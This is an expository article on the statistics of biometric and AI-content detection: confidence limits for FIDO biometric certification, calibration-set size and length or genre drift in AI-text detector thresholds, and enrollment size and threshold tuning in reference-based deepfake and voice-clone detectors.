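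The pairs overlap. In a group of 25, each person belongs to 24 of the 300 pairs, and someone whose voice resembles many others can cause false accepts in several of them. Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, give the variance of a false accept rate measured on all pairs among *G* people as

[2/(*G*(*G* − 1))] *V* + [4(*G* − 2)/(*G*(*G* − 1))] *C*

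where *V* is the variance of the result for a single pair and *C* is the covariance between two pairs that share a person. When *C* is zero, only the left-hand term remains, and it is the variance that independent pairs would have. Writing *c* for *C*/*V*, the pairs have a design effect of 1 + 2(*G* − 2)*c*, since every pair shares a person with 2(*G* − 2) others.

| People | Pairs | Effective pairs if *c* = 0.01 | If *c* = 0.1 | If *c* = 0.5, the maximum |
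|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 300 | 205 | 54 | 12 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 1,672 | 240 | 50 |
| 245 | 29,890 | 5,101 | 603 | 122 |
| 775 | 299,925 | 18,221 | 1,928 | 387 |

In the extreme case, each person's own tendencies entirely determine the results, and the pairs count as only half as many independent trials as there are people. Real systems should fall well short of that. Fogliato and colleagues found that the ratio of *C* to *V* rises as the false accept rate moves away from zero, so overlap affects a strict system that accepts one stranger in 10,000 less than a lax one that accepts one in ten.

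### What a FIDO certificate rests on

The FIDO Alliance, an industry body, has a testing program for biometric login components, which covers fingerprints, faces, eyes and voices. The program has four levels under version 4.1 of the test rules, dated January 2025.

| Level | People in the accuracy test | False accept rate the laboratory must confirm | Vendor's own claim of 1 in 10,000 or better | Highest accept rate for attacks |
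|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioLevel 1 | 25 | 1% | required | 15% |
| BioLevel 1+ | 245 | 0.01% | optional | 15% |
| BioLevel 2 | 25 | 1% | required | 7% |
| BioLevel 2+ | 245 | 0.01% | optional | 7% |

The document contradicts itself on these levels. Its running text sets the 1% limit for BioLevels 1 and 1+ and the 0.01% limit for BioLevels 2 and 2+. The figures above follow the document's table of levels and its section on test size, which agree with each other. They also fit the arithmetic, since a test with 25 people could not confirm a rate of 0.01%.

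When a laboratory finds no false accepts, it uses a version of the rule of three with 80% confidence instead of 95%, which replaces the 3 with −ln 0.20, or 1.61. For 25 people, the limit is 1.61/300, or 0.54%, which is below the required 1%. At 95% confidence, the same result would only just support 1%. For 245 people, the limits are 0.0054% at 80% confidence and 0.01% at 95%.

Both calculations treat the pairs as independent. The rules are stricter about false rejects, counting 25 people as 25 trials even though each person makes ten attempts. If there are no false rejects, the upper limit on the error rate is 6.4%, just under the 7% allowed.

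At the 25-person levels, the laboratory's clean test supports a false accept rate of about 1 in 190, while the vendor attests to 1 in 10,000 using its own data from at least 245 subjects. For fingerprints, those subjects can come from as few as 123 people, because up to four fingers of one person count as separate subjects. The laboratory checks that the vendor's report follows the rules and that the average false accept rate in its own test is no higher than the attested rate.

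In that check, 25 people making ten attempts each give 25 × 24 × 10 = 6,000 comparisons. A single false accept is a rate of 1 in 6,000, so a system claimed to have a rate of 1 in 10,000 passes only if there are none. Suppose the system's true rate is 1 in 1,000, ten times what the vendor claims. If all 6,000 comparisons were independent, it would pass about 0.25% of the time. If comparisons between the same two people always gave the same result, there would be only 300 separate trials, and it would pass 74% of the time.

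### The bootstrap that FIDO laboratories run

If there are any false accepts, the laboratory calculates its limit with a bootstrap that starts from people. For a test with *n* people who make *m* attempts each, one round goes as follows:

1. Draw *n* people at random with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. For each person drawn, draw *n* − 1 references with replacement from those of other people.
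3. For each person drawn, draw *m* of that person's own attempts with replacement.
4. Calculate the false accept rate on the resulting comparisons.

The laboratory repeats this at least 1,000 times and takes the rate that 80% of the rounds fall below. The system passes if that rate is under the limit for its level.

The FIDO Alliance illustrates the procedure with a simulation of 245 people who make five attempts each, although its rules now require ten. That gives 245 × 244 × 5 = 298,900 comparisons. With 23 false accepts, the observed rate is 1 in 13,000 and the upper limit at 80% confidence is 1 in 10,000, so the system just passes. At 95% confidence, it could have had at most 17 false accepts.

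The simulation scattered its errors at random over the comparisons, so it leaves out the clustering of errors within people that makes a bootstrap over people worthwhile. An exact calculation for 298,900 independent trials would allow 24 false accepts, close to the 23 here. If one person's attempts caused all 23, that person would appear at least twice in about 26% of the bootstrap rounds, which typically means 46 or more false accepts. More than 20% of the rounds would then exceed 1 in 10,000, and the system would fail even though its observed rate was the same.

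This procedure closely resembles the two-level bootstrap, which Fogliato and colleagues advise against. They simulated tests with 50 people and five images of each, compared six methods, and counted how often each method's 95% interval contained the true rate. For false accepts, the two-level bootstrap's intervals contained the true rate less than 95% of the time at every error rate they tried. The same was true of the subsets bootstrap, which resamples people along with every comparison that involves them. Both methods underestimate the variance that arises when comparisons share people. In one example, the true rate of false accepts was 10% for both algorithms, but intervals from either method could have led a reader to conclude that one algorithm was worse.

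A Wilson interval that treats all comparisons as independent was also too narrow. Adding people made the problem worse, because the design effect grows with the number of people while the interval keeps shrinking as if every new pair were independent evidence.

Fogliato and colleagues recommend a Wilson interval with a different sample size. They replace the number of comparisons with *p̂*(1 − *p̂*) divided by an estimate of the false accept rate's variance that accounts for comparisons sharing people, with a minimum of half the number of people. In the simulations, the interval's coverage stayed close to 95%. On real police mugshots, sampled 50 people at a time, coverage sometimes fell short, possibly because photographs taken on the same day shared a camera and lighting.

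Two other bootstraps worked well when there were many errors. The vertex bootstrap draws people at random and keeps only the comparisons among those drawn. The double-or-nothing bootstrap randomly gives each person a weight of 0 or 2, then weights each comparison by the product of its two people's weights.

These bootstraps all fail when a test finds no errors. Every data set drawn from error-free results is also error-free, so all 1,000 rates are zero and so is the limit. The textbook interval has the same flaw. The FIDO Alliance avoids it by switching to the 1.61 rule. Oddly, this means the analysis allows for differences between people when a test has one false accept, but treats 29,890 overlapping pairs as independent when it has none. The rule does at least count each pair only once, however many attempts the two people made.

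When a test produces no errors, the adjusted Wilson interval has no data for estimating the covariance, so it falls back on its minimum sample size. For 245 people that is 122, which gives an upper end of about 3%, hundreds of times the 0.0054% from the 1.61 rule. The right limit for a strict system is probably much closer to the lower figure, since overlap matters less when errors are rare, but a test without errors can't show how close.

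### Impostors who make no effort

The FIDO Alliance notes that its false accept rate covers only people who make no effort to pass as someone else, so none of the rates above applies to clones. Wayman, Possolo and Mansfield make the general point in *Fundamental issues in biometric performance testing* that testers usually measure only a proxy for what they want to know.

The rules require a separate test for attacks, with 15 people whatever the level. The laboratory chooses 14 kinds of attack, such as a fake finger made from a particular gelatin recipe. For each kind, it prepares one fake per person and tries each fake ten times, which makes 150 tries. The 7% limit allows at most 10 successes, and the 15% limit at most 22.

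These are raw counts, without the upper confidence limit that the rules require for strangers. Even if all 150 tries were independent, 10 successes would fit a true rate anywhere from 3% to 12%. Ten tries with the same fake against the same person are unlikely to be independent. If they always succeed or fail together, the 150 tries count as only 15. A kind of attack that never succeeded in 150 tries could then still have a true success rate as high as 18%, compared with 2% if the tries were independent.

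The raw count also doesn't show who is vulnerable. Suppose one of the 14 kinds of attack is a cloned voice. A login system that accepted all ten clones of one person's voice and none of the other 14 people's would let through 10 of 150 attempts, which meets the stricter limit.

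## What happens when the threshold is set on too few human examples?

The same threshold can be strict for one detector and lax for another, so Li and Wan (2025), in *Who Writes What*, set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 5% of human texts.

The university set its threshold the same way, using its 100 old essays and a target false positive rate of 1%. A different 100 essays would have produced a different threshold, so the "1% false positive rate" is itself an estimate.

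### Ranking a new essay among old ones

Much recent work sets thresholds by conformal calibration, which uses the order of the scores and ignores their size. With *m* human calibration texts and a target rate *α*, it works like this:

1. Run the detector on the *m* calibration texts and keep the scores.
2. Score the new text and count the calibration texts that score at least as high.
3. Add one to the count and divide by *m* + 1. The result is the new text's p-value.
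4. Flag the text if its p-value is *α* or less.

If a person wrote the new essay and it comes from the same source as the *m* calibration essays, it is equally likely to hold any rank among the *m* + 1 essays. To get a p-value of *α* or less, it must rank in the top *α*(*m* + 1), and the chance of that is at most *α*. Mandap, Hipolito and colleagues (2026) prove this for text detectors, including cases where scores tie, in *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening*. The proof assumes nothing about the shape of the score distribution, but it does need the texts to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling the new essay in among the old ones would not change any probabilities.

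The lowest possible p-value is 1/(*m* + 1), which an essay gets when it outscores all *m* human texts. A target of 1% therefore requires at least 99 human texts, and a target of 0.1% requires at least 999. With 50 essays, the university could not flag any essay at a 1% target. With 99, it could flag only an essay that outscored all of them.

Repeated checks raise the minimum number of human texts needed for calibration. Mandap and colleagues give the example of running three detectors on four lengths of the same document, which creates 12 chances of a false flag. If the 12 checks share a 1% false-flag target equally, the minimum rises from 99 texts to 1,199. The minimum stays at 99 if the tester fixes the sequence of checks in advance, records each calibration text's most suspicious result over the whole sequence, and ranks new texts against those results.

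### The rate that one calibration set delivers

The 1% in the proof is an average over all the calibration sets the university might have collected. But the university collects only one, and the threshold from that set may be too low or too high.

The size of this error follows from the ranks. Flagging p-values of *α* or less is the same as flagging every text that scores above the *k*-th highest calibration score, where *k* is *α*(*m* + 1) rounded down. For any human text, let *u* be the share of all human texts that score higher. If scores do not tie, *u* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 for a randomly chosen human text. The text that sets the threshold has the *k*-th smallest *u* among *m* such draws, and its *u* is the detector's real false positive rate. The *k*-th smallest of *m* uniform random numbers has a known distribution:

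real false positive rate ~ Beta(*k*, *m* + 1 − *k*), with an average of *k*/(*m* + 1)

For 100 essays and a 1% target, *k* is 1 and the distribution is Beta(1, 100). The real rate exceeds some value *r* only if none of the 100 calibration essays is in the top fraction *r* of human scores. The probability of that is (1 − *r*)¹⁰⁰, the same formula as for a test with no errors. The university therefore has a 37% chance of a real rate above 1% and a 13% chance of one above 2%. The middle 95% of the distribution runs from 0.025% to 3.62%, or from about 2 to about 340 false accusations among 9,500 human-written essays.

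Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, measured this spread by simulation. They generated artificial scores for human passages of 50 tokens (words or pieces of words), set a threshold for a 1% false positive rate, and measured the actual rate on 100,000 more passages. They repeated this 200 times for each calibration set size. The last column of the table gives the range from the Beta formula.

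| Human texts in the calibration set | *k* | Average real rate | Middle 95% of real rates in the simulation | Middle 95% from the Beta formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | none | no valid threshold | – | – |
| 100 | 1 | 0.93% | 0.02% to 3.71% | 0.03% to 3.62% |
| 200 | 2 | 0.94% | 0.09% to 2.40% | 0.12% to 2.75% |
| 500 | 5 | 1.05% | 0.28% to 2.15% | 0.33% to 2.04% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.03% | 0.52% to 1.78% | 0.48% to 1.70% |
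| 2,000 | 20 | 1.00% | 0.64% to 1.37% | 0.61% to 1.48% |

The simulation agrees with the formula about as well as 200 repetitions allow, since only five of them fall beyond each end of a 95% range. The average stays near 1% in every row, so reporting only the average would hide the difference between 100 texts and 2,000.

Janga and Zhan also tried this on real writing, with a 5% target. They took 4,500 human passages of 50 tokens from Wikipedia, news articles and Amazon reviews, drew 1,000 random subsets of each size, and tested the resulting thresholds for two detectors on a fixed set of other passages. One detector scores a passage by its log-likelihood, which is how predictable its words are according to the language model GPT-2. The other, Binoculars, compares how surprising a text is under two related language models.

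| Human texts in the calibration set | Log-likelihood: average and middle 95% | Binoculars: average and middle 95% | Middle 95% from the Beta formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.09% (0.27% to 10.10%) | 3.70% (0.33% to 10.44%) | 0.5% to 10.7% |
| 100 | 5.11% (1.87% to 9.77%) | 4.73% (1.87% to 10.17%) | 1.6% to 9.9% |
| 500 | 5.14% (3.68% to 7.56%) | 4.79% (3.01% to 6.42%) | 3.3% to 7.1% |
| 1,500 | 5.08% (4.28% to 5.95%) | 4.82% (4.01% to 5.69%) | 4.0% to 6.2% |

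With 50 texts, the average false positive rate falls to about 4% because of rounding. Five percent of 51 is 2.55, which rounds down to 2, so the threshold is the second-highest score and the average rate is 2/51, or 3.9%. In the bottom row, the measured ranges are narrower than the formula's, probably because subsets of 1,500 drawn from the same 4,500 passages overlap heavily. A university that collected 1,500 new texts should expect the formula's wider range.

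### How many texts are enough

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the variance of the real false positive rate as *α*(1 − *α*)/(*m* + 2), where *α* is the target rate and *m* is the number of calibration texts. For a 1% target and 100 texts, the standard deviation is about one percentage point, as large as the target. As a fraction of the target, it is roughly 1/√*k*, where *k* is the number of calibration texts that score at or above the threshold. The usual advice to use about 1,000 texts comes from *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), which works with a 10% target. At that target, 1,000 texts typically keep the real rate between 8% and 12%. The same relative precision at a 1% target would take about 11,000 texts.

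*Watermark in the Classroom* (2025) proposes a method for detecting when students use more AI help than their instructor allows. It tests calibration sets of 30, 50 and 200 samples and finds that false positives stay around or below 5% on average. But by the Beta formula, an individual instructor with 30 samples could have an actual false positive rate anywhere from 0.1% to 11.6%. At the upper end, in a class of 100 students who all followed the rules, about a dozen would be wrongly flagged.

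A university that wants to be 95% sure its false positive rate is below 1%, not just 1% on average, can set the threshold at the highest of 299 human scores or the second-highest of 473. Supporting a 1% claim with a test also takes 299 human texts if there are no errors and 473 if there is one. With the 299-text threshold, the false positive rate averages 0.33%, so the detector will miss more AI-written essays than it would at 1%.

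*Steer-to-Detect* (2026) instead adds an allowance to its stated limit. For *n* calibration texts and a chance *δ* that the limit fails, the allowance is √(ln(2/*δ*)/(2*n*)) + 1/*n*. With 1,000 texts and *δ* at 5%, the allowance is 4.4 percentage points, so a 1% target has a ceiling of 5.4%, compared with about 1.6% under the Beta formula. The ceiling is so much higher because the allowance is the same for every target, however small.

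### When the texts get shorter

Collecting more calibration texts narrows the Beta range, but the formula applies only if new texts resemble them. The two can easily differ in length, for example if the university calibrates on full essays and then runs the detector on paragraph-long exam answers.

Many detectors average some statistic over all the tokens in a text. An average over 10 tokens varies more than one over 200, so human scores spread out as texts get shorter, and more of them cross a fixed threshold. Suppose human texts in the calibration set have an average score *μ*₀ with standard deviation *σ*₀, and the threshold is *z* standard deviations above the average (1.645 for a 5% rate, 2.326 for 1%). If the human texts that the detector meets later have average *μ*₁ and standard deviation *σ*₁, and scores are roughly normal, then

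real false positive rate = 1 − Φ(*z* *σ*₀/*σ*₁ + (*μ*₀ − *μ*₁)/*σ*₁)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For an average over tokens, *σ*₀/*σ*₁ is √(*n*/*n*₀), with *n*₀ the old length and *n* the new one. This is Janga and Zhan's formula for threshold drift. If the average human score does not change with length, a 1% threshold gives 5.0% on texts half as long and 12.2% on texts a quarter as long.

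Janga and Zhan set thresholds for a 5% false positive rate on 200-token passages, then applied them to human passages of 10 tokens. The detector Binoculars flagged 29.4% of these as AI-generated. Its average score for human text was 0.899 at every length, so only the spread of scores changed. The formula predicts a false positive rate of 36% if the spread is inversely proportional to the square root of passage length, and 29% with the spread they measured.

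The log-likelihood detector flagged only 1.0% of the 10-token human passages. Its average human score fell from −3.46 at 200 tokens to −5.48 at 10, presumably because GPT-2 has little context from which to predict the first few words. The threshold from the 200-token passages was −3.46 + 1.645 × 0.42, or −2.77. That is almost two standard deviations above the 10-token average, where the standard deviation is 1.37. The formula therefore correctly predicts a drop in the rate, but to about 2.5% rather than 1.0%.

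Log-likelihood is a poor detector of short texts despite the low rate. Even with a threshold set specifically for 10 tokens, it caught 3.7% of the AI passages, fewer than the 5% it would have caught by flagging 5% of them at random. Binoculars caught 10.5% at 10 tokens and 59.1% at 200. Janga and Zhan recommend that a detector return no verdict at lengths where it catches too little AI text. If detectors had to catch 80% of AI text, none of the three they tested could return a verdict at any length up to 200 tokens.

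Part of the drift in this experiment may come from a change in the kind of writing rather than in length. Only 102 of the news articles had 200 tokens, so news made up 2.5% of the long passages and a third of the shorter ones. The Binoculars threshold flagged 19.1% of human passages at 100 tokens and 16.7% at 50, although the formula predicts about 12% and 21%. The change in writing could explain why the rate was higher at 100 tokens than at 50.

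The remedy is to set a separate threshold for each length. Across 300 random divisions of the documents into calibration and test sets, this gave an average rate between 4.93% and 5.02% for every combination of three detectors and six lengths. The rates from single divisions mostly fell between 3.2% and 7.1%. Some of that variation comes from the test passages, since a finite test set adds its own randomness to the Beta spread, as *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) points out.

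Separate thresholds for different text lengths use up calibration texts quickly. Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Bounding False Positives*, had already proposed one threshold for every 100 tokens of length. With a 0.5% false-positive target on their own data, this raised the share of AI text that Binoculars caught from 70% to 84%. They calibrated on 5,000 human texts, which would be split among ten length bands for a detector that reads up to 1,024 tokens. With 500 texts in each band, the real false-positive rate for a 0.5% target could be anywhere from 0.05% to 1.1% in a given band. Wider bands hold more texts, but false-positive rates then vary with length inside each band again. When Janga and Zhan used a single threshold for all passages of 10 to 100 tokens, Binoculars flagged 10.6% of the shortest human passages and 1.4% of the longest.

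Zhu and colleagues state that no more than the target share of future human texts will be misclassified as AI-generated. The measured rates in their experiments stayed within the target, but the theorem they rely on limits only the average rate across calibration sets. Even with all 5,000 texts in one band and a 1% target, nearly half of all possible calibration sets would give a real misclassification rate above 1%, though seldom above 1.3%.

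### When the writing is of a different kind

Janga and Zhan set a log-likelihood threshold for 50-token passages using all three sources together. It flagged 4.9% of human passages, almost exactly the 5% target, but it flagged 13.2% of the Wikipedia passages and 0.8% of the news passages. The drift formula also explains this difference if we replace length with the kind of writing. If scores are roughly normal, these rates put the threshold 1.1 standard deviations above the average Wikipedia score and 2.4 above the average news score. Wikipedia prose is evidently more predictable to GPT-2, and this detector treats predictable text as machine-made.

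More passages in the same proportions would have given the same split with greater precision. The conformal guarantee covers the mixture as a whole. Mandap and colleagues note that it does not hold separately for each text length or subgroup, so a detector can flag 1% of human texts on average while flagging some groups of writers far more often. They add that a flag means only that a text is unusual for the human collection it was compared with, and people outside that collection may write differently.

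Zhu and colleagues calibrated Binoculars on one collection at a time, targeting a 1% false positive rate, and tested it on the others. Calibrating only on BBC news, only on academic abstracts or only on answers from an online forum gave higher false positive rates than calibrating on a broad mixture.

A similar problem affects watermarks, which are hidden statistical signals that an AI company adds to its model's output using a secret key. In *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026) used conformal calibration, which relies on sample texts, to set the detection threshold for Google's SynthID. The false positive rate on Python code exceeded their 1% target for every key they tried. They recommend against calibrated thresholds wherever false positives would do serious harm. That advice is practical for some watermarks, because their thresholds can come from a probability calculation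 that does not depend on sample texts. Detectors of unwatermarked AI writing have no such calculation, so the university's best option is to calibrate on essays like the ones it will screen.

*Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that keeps separate collections of human-written text for eight categories, including news, medicine and legislation. The user can choose the category. If the user doesn't, the detector takes the highest of the eight p-values, which makes a flag less likely. The paper's guarantee applies only as the calibration set grows without limit, so it is weaker than the rank argument, which holds on average for a set of any size.

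The test of the eight categories was small. With a target false positive rate of 1%, the measured rate was 0% for three categories and 2.7% for news. All the reported rates are close to multiples of 1/150, which suggests about 150 human texts per category. If so, the detector wrongly flagged four news texts, and the real rate for news could be anywhere from 0.7% to 6.7%. The real rates for the three categories with no false positives could be as high as 2%.

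Zhou and colleagues also tested the detector on 2,000 human texts from RAID, a public benchmark they had not used to build it. The false positive rates were 0.7% for a 1% target, 5.0% for 5% and 12.7% for 10%. The 12.7% rate is too far above its target to be chance, since its 95% interval is about 11% to 14%. At the 1% target, the detector caught 45% of the benchmark's GPT-4 texts, compared with 83% to 99% of the AI texts in each of its own eight categories.

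## How many genuine samples of a person are enough to expose a fake?

A detector's reference set can be as narrow as one person's genuine work. A bank with recordings of a customer, or a university with a student's supervised essays, can check whether a new item fits that person without any examples of fakes. These sets are usually tiny, and how much that matters depends on how the detector compares the new item with the old ones.

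### From enrolled samples to a verdict

Reference-based detectors for faces, voices and text mostly work in the same way:

1. Researchers train an encoder, a program that turns an item into a list of numbers called an embedding, on samples from many people. Training pushes one person's embeddings together and different people's embeddings apart.
2. The user runs the encoder on the enrolled samples and stores the results.
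3. The user runs the encoder on the new item and computes its similarity to each enrolled sample. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated.
4. The detector reduces these similarities to one score, either their average or the highest of them.
5. The detector accepts the item as genuine if the score reaches a threshold.

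The protected person's samples aren't used until step 2, so the bank can add a customer without retraining anything. *CUPID*, the video detector described earlier, works this way. It trained its encoder on genuine videos of several thousand celebrities, first flattening each face into a map where each position always shows the same part of the face. With ten enrolled videos, ten frames from each and ten frames from the suspect video, its highest-similarity score comes from 1,000 comparisons.

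The choice between average and highest similarity matters when a person's samples differ from one another. Suppose a customer enrolled two recordings from a desk phone and one from a car, and now calls from the car. The call's similarities to the three recordings are 0.50, 0.50 and 0.80. A clone of the customer's voice gets 0.65, 0.65 and 0.60. The clone has the higher average (0.63 against 0.60), but the customer has the higher maximum (0.80 against 0.65). The highest-similarity rule works with varied samples as long as one of them resembles the new item. However, one bad enrolled sample can cause a fake to be accepted, and the highest similarity tends to rise with the number of comparisons, for fakes as well as for genuine items.

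### What a few samples leave out

If 20% of the customer's calls come from a car and the bank enrolls calls at random, the chance that *R* enrolled calls include none from a car is 0.8ᴿ. That is 51% for three calls and 11% for ten, and it takes 14 calls to bring it below 5%. For a situation that accounts for 10% of calls, it takes 29. The number needed is roughly 3 divided by the situation's share of calls, the same approximation as the rule of three.

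Enrolled samples are rarely random, though. If a customer records them all in one sitting, they capture only one microphone, one room and one mood, however many clips the bank cuts from the recording. *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution* (Kato, 2026) shows the effect with Japanese voice actors. The program it tested matched each new clip to the actor with the most similar stored clip. When the actor's stored clips could come from the same source recording as the new clip, the program named the wrong actor 14% of the time with an encoder trained on English speakers and 2.5% of the time with one trained on Japanese voice actors. When the stored clips had to come from a different recording, the error rates rose to 38.5% and 18.6%.

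Speaking style has a similar effect. Yamamoto and colleagues, whom Kato cites, had ten female voice actors perform the same text in five character styles. A speaker-recognition program had an equal error rate of 2.6% within one style and 25.1% across styles. The equal error rate is measured at the threshold where false accepts and false rejects are equally common, and the non-matching speakers in this test were other actors.

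Some detectors estimate how much a person normally varies and allow for it. *MOTIF* (Affatato, Mandelli and colleagues, 2026), a video detector from the same laboratory as *CUPID*, scores each of a person's enrolled videos against the others. It then expresses a new video's score as the number of standard deviations above or below the average of those scores. If a politician's genuine videos average 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.05, a suspect video that scores 0.55 is three standard deviations below the average.

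The standard deviation is an estimate from the enrolled videos. If the scores are roughly normal and independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation is 0.7 to 1.8 times the measured value with ten videos, and 0.5 to 6.3 times with three. With three videos, a suspect video whose score seems to be three standard deviations too low may therefore be only half a standard deviation too low.

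*MOTIF* also rescales each direction of the embedding by how much the person varies along it. Each embedding has 192 numbers, and the detector computes an embedding for every three-second window of video, starting a new window every 1.5 seconds. Measuring variation in every direction takes at least 193 windows, or nearly five minutes of footage. With less, the software must use assumed values for the missing variation. Affatato and colleagues report no experiment on how accuracy changes with the number of enrolled videos.

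### Ten videos instead of one

*CUPID*, a June 2026 paper, tested this by varying the number of enrolled videos per person and the number of frames from each video. It measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen genuine video of a person scores higher than a randomly chosen fake of that person. An AUC of 50% is equivalent to guessing, and 100% is perfect separation.

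On FakeAVCeleb, a set of celebrity deepfakes, using ten genuine videos of a person for reference instead of one raised the AUC by 11 points, and by more than 13 points on heavily compressed copies. On DeepSpeak, which contains fakes from more recent tools, the gains were 7 points and, on compressed copies, almost 5. They were smaller on KoDF, a Korean set. Taking more frames from each video did almost nothing, and on DeepSpeak one frame per video did slightly better than 15. Frames from the same video share a camera, haircut and lighting, so extra ones add little information.

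The detector's AUC on FakeAVCeleb was 90% with ten enrolled videos and eleven points lower, around 79%, with one. If the scores for genuine and fake videos are roughly normal with equal spread, a threshold that wrongly rejects 5% of genuine videos catches about 57% of fakes with ten enrolled videos and 31% with one.

Gains are reported only for up to ten videos, so it's unclear whether 20 would do better. The gains also depend on the encoder. On KoDF, the detector reached an AUC of only 79% with ten enrolled videos. The researchers suspect this is because Korean faces are rare in the encoder's training data. If an encoder barely distinguishes between people in a group, more footage of one of them probably won't fix that.

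### When one second seems to be enough

*Referee* (Boo, Lee and Lee, 2025) compares a suspect video with a single enrolled clip of the person's face and voice. On FakeAVCeleb, its detector had an AUC of 99.71% whether that clip lasted one, two or three seconds.

The detector's 98.9% accuracy with one second of genuine footage, compared with 99.2% with three, is weak evidence that one second is enough. When the researchers removed the identity information that comes from the enrolled clip, the AUC was still 99.33%. They had trained the detector on 70% of FakeAVCeleb and tested it on the other 30%, so it had already been trained on fakes from the same generators and could recognize new ones with little help from the clip. If the clip hardly matters, its length can't matter much either. The accuracy figures are also less impressive than they look, because about 98% of the videos in FakeAVCeleb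 are fake, and calling every video fake would score 97.7%.

Boo and colleagues' detector had an AUC of 79.8% on FaceForensics++, which it was not trained on, slightly below the 81.3% of an older reference-based detector. On KoDF its AUC was 99.4%, but that test had 100 genuine and 100 fake videos, which gives a standard error of roughly half a point, too large to distinguish the detector from its closest rival at 99.2%.

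*MOTIF* offers better evidence that detection can work well with little information, because it was trained only on genuine videos of other people. It describes each face with 150 numbers for shape, expression and position. The 80 shape numbers alone gave an average AUC of 90.4%, against 90.6% for all 150. On face swaps in DeepSpeak, all 150 reached 99.5%, which makes sense, since a swapped face has someone else's shape.

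Lip-sync fakes keep the person's own face and change only the mouth, so that it matches new audio. On FakeAVCeleb's lip-sync videos, the same description had an AUC of 58.3%, not much better than chance. Adding a separate description of how the lips move raised the AUC to 67.4%. On KoDF's lip-sync videos, which came from the same software, the original description reached 96.4%, so something about the data sets other than the generator must explain much of the gap. *CUPID*'s researchers left lip-sync videos out of their tests because such fakes don't change the identity of the face. That is a fair limit on the detector's purpose, but a politician's office that buys it should know that its 90% on FakeAVCeleb excludes lip-sync fakes. If a fake preserves the feature that the encoder measures, enrolling more videos won't expose it.

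### A threshold tuned on the answers

DF-TIMIT is an older set of face swaps recorded under controlled conditions, and both *CUPID* and *MOTIF* score 100% on it. *CUPID* does so regardless of how many videos are enrolled, so the paper rightly leaves the set out of its experiment on enrollment size. It still includes DF-TIMIT in its averages. Without that set, the detector's average AUC on videos of original quality falls from 89.3% to 85.7%. DF-TIMIT also has only 13 genuine videos of each person, so enrolling ten leaves three to test on.

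A less visible advantage comes from the threshold. Both papers report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of genuine videos accepted and the share of fakes rejected. For each person, they use whichever threshold gives the best result on the test videos. They justify this by pointing out that someone protecting one particular person could tune the threshold for that person. But the protector would have to choose it before seeing the suspect video, whereas the papers choose it after scoring the test videos.

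With few videos per person, the difference is large. Suppose a worthless detector gives every video a random score, and a person has *n* genuine and *n* fake test videos. Each threshold splits the videos differently, and some split will look good by luck. The average balanced accuracy at the best threshold is

1/2 + [4ⁿ/C(2*n*, *n*) − 1]/(4*n*)

where C(2*n*, *n*) is the number of ways to choose *n* items from 2*n*. For three videos of each kind this gives 68%, for ten 62%, and for a hundred 54%, all for a detector that has learned nothing.

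The published tables show signs of this. In *CUPID*'s comparison, the general deepfake detector FTCN had an AUC of 28% on compressed FakeAVCeleb videos, which means it usually ranked the fake above the genuine video. Its balanced accuracy was still 55.6% with the best threshold for each person, compared with 50.1% with one threshold for everybody. *MOTIF*'s AUC on lip-sync videos was 58.3%, but its balanced accuracy was 77.1%. With normally distributed scores, plenty of data and one threshold, an AUC that low would correspond to a balanced accuracy of about 56%. Besides luck, part of the excess comes from people whose fakes outscore their genuine videos. They lower the average AUC, but their balanced accuracy at the best threshold is never below 50%.

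For *CUPID*, using one shared threshold instead of one per person lowers average balanced accuracy from 88.3% to 83.0%. The shared threshold is also the best one in hindsight, so 83.0% is still somewhat generous.

People differ enough to make personal thresholds attractive. Among Kato's voice actors, each actor's best threshold ranged from 0.60 to 0.75 with the English-trained encoder, and a single threshold rejected more than one in five genuine clips for 63% of them. But it is hard to find enough samples to set a personal threshold reliably. By the ranking argument for calibration sets, ten genuine videos that the detector has not already used as enrolled samples cannot support a target stricter than one false rejection in 11.

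### Tracing a voice to its generator

Investigators can use the same method to ask which program made a fake. The enrolled samples are then known clips from one generator, and a false accept is a match with a clip from a different generator. Wang, Ao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Audio Deepfake Verification*, using either one known clip per generator or the averaged embeddings of five. In a third version, they also averaged the embeddings of five new clips, which assumes the investigator already knows they came from the same source. They set the threshold on separate validation data.

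| Test set | Known clips | New clips | Equal error rate | False accepts at the preset threshold | False rejects at the preset threshold | False rejects when false accepts are 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADD2023 | 1 | 1 | 25.0% | 14.2% | 33.1% | 65.3% |
| ADD2023 | 5 | 1 | 14.8% | 14.7% | 14.8% | 52.0% |
| ADD2023 | 5 | 5 | 4.2% | 21.4% | 0.5% | 31.2% |
| Demo pages | 1 | 1 | 37.2% | 17.6% | 57.0% | 91.1% |
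| Demo pages | 5 | 1 | 30.8% | 47.0% | 17.4% | 89.1% |
| Demo pages | 5 | 5 | 17.0% | 84.1% | 0.2% | 88.7% |

The equal error rate improves with every added reference clip. But on clips that the researchers gathered from the demo pages of eight recent speech generators, the false accept rate at the preset threshold nearly quintuples as reference clips are added.

Averaging probably explains both. Suppose each clip's embedding is the sum of a part that all synthetic speech shares, a part specific to the generator and some noise specific to the clip, with squared lengths of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. Two single clips then have a similarity of about 0.40 if they come from different generators and about 0.50 if they come from the same one, so 0.45 is a sensible threshold. Averaging five clips on each side shrinks the noise from 0.5 to 0.1 and raises the two similarities to 0.67 and 0.83. The wider gap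 makes them easier to separate with a new threshold, but both are far above 0.45, so a detector that keeps the old one accepts everything. A bank that keeps adding samples to its customers' files without changing its threshold could gradually become too permissive for the same reason.

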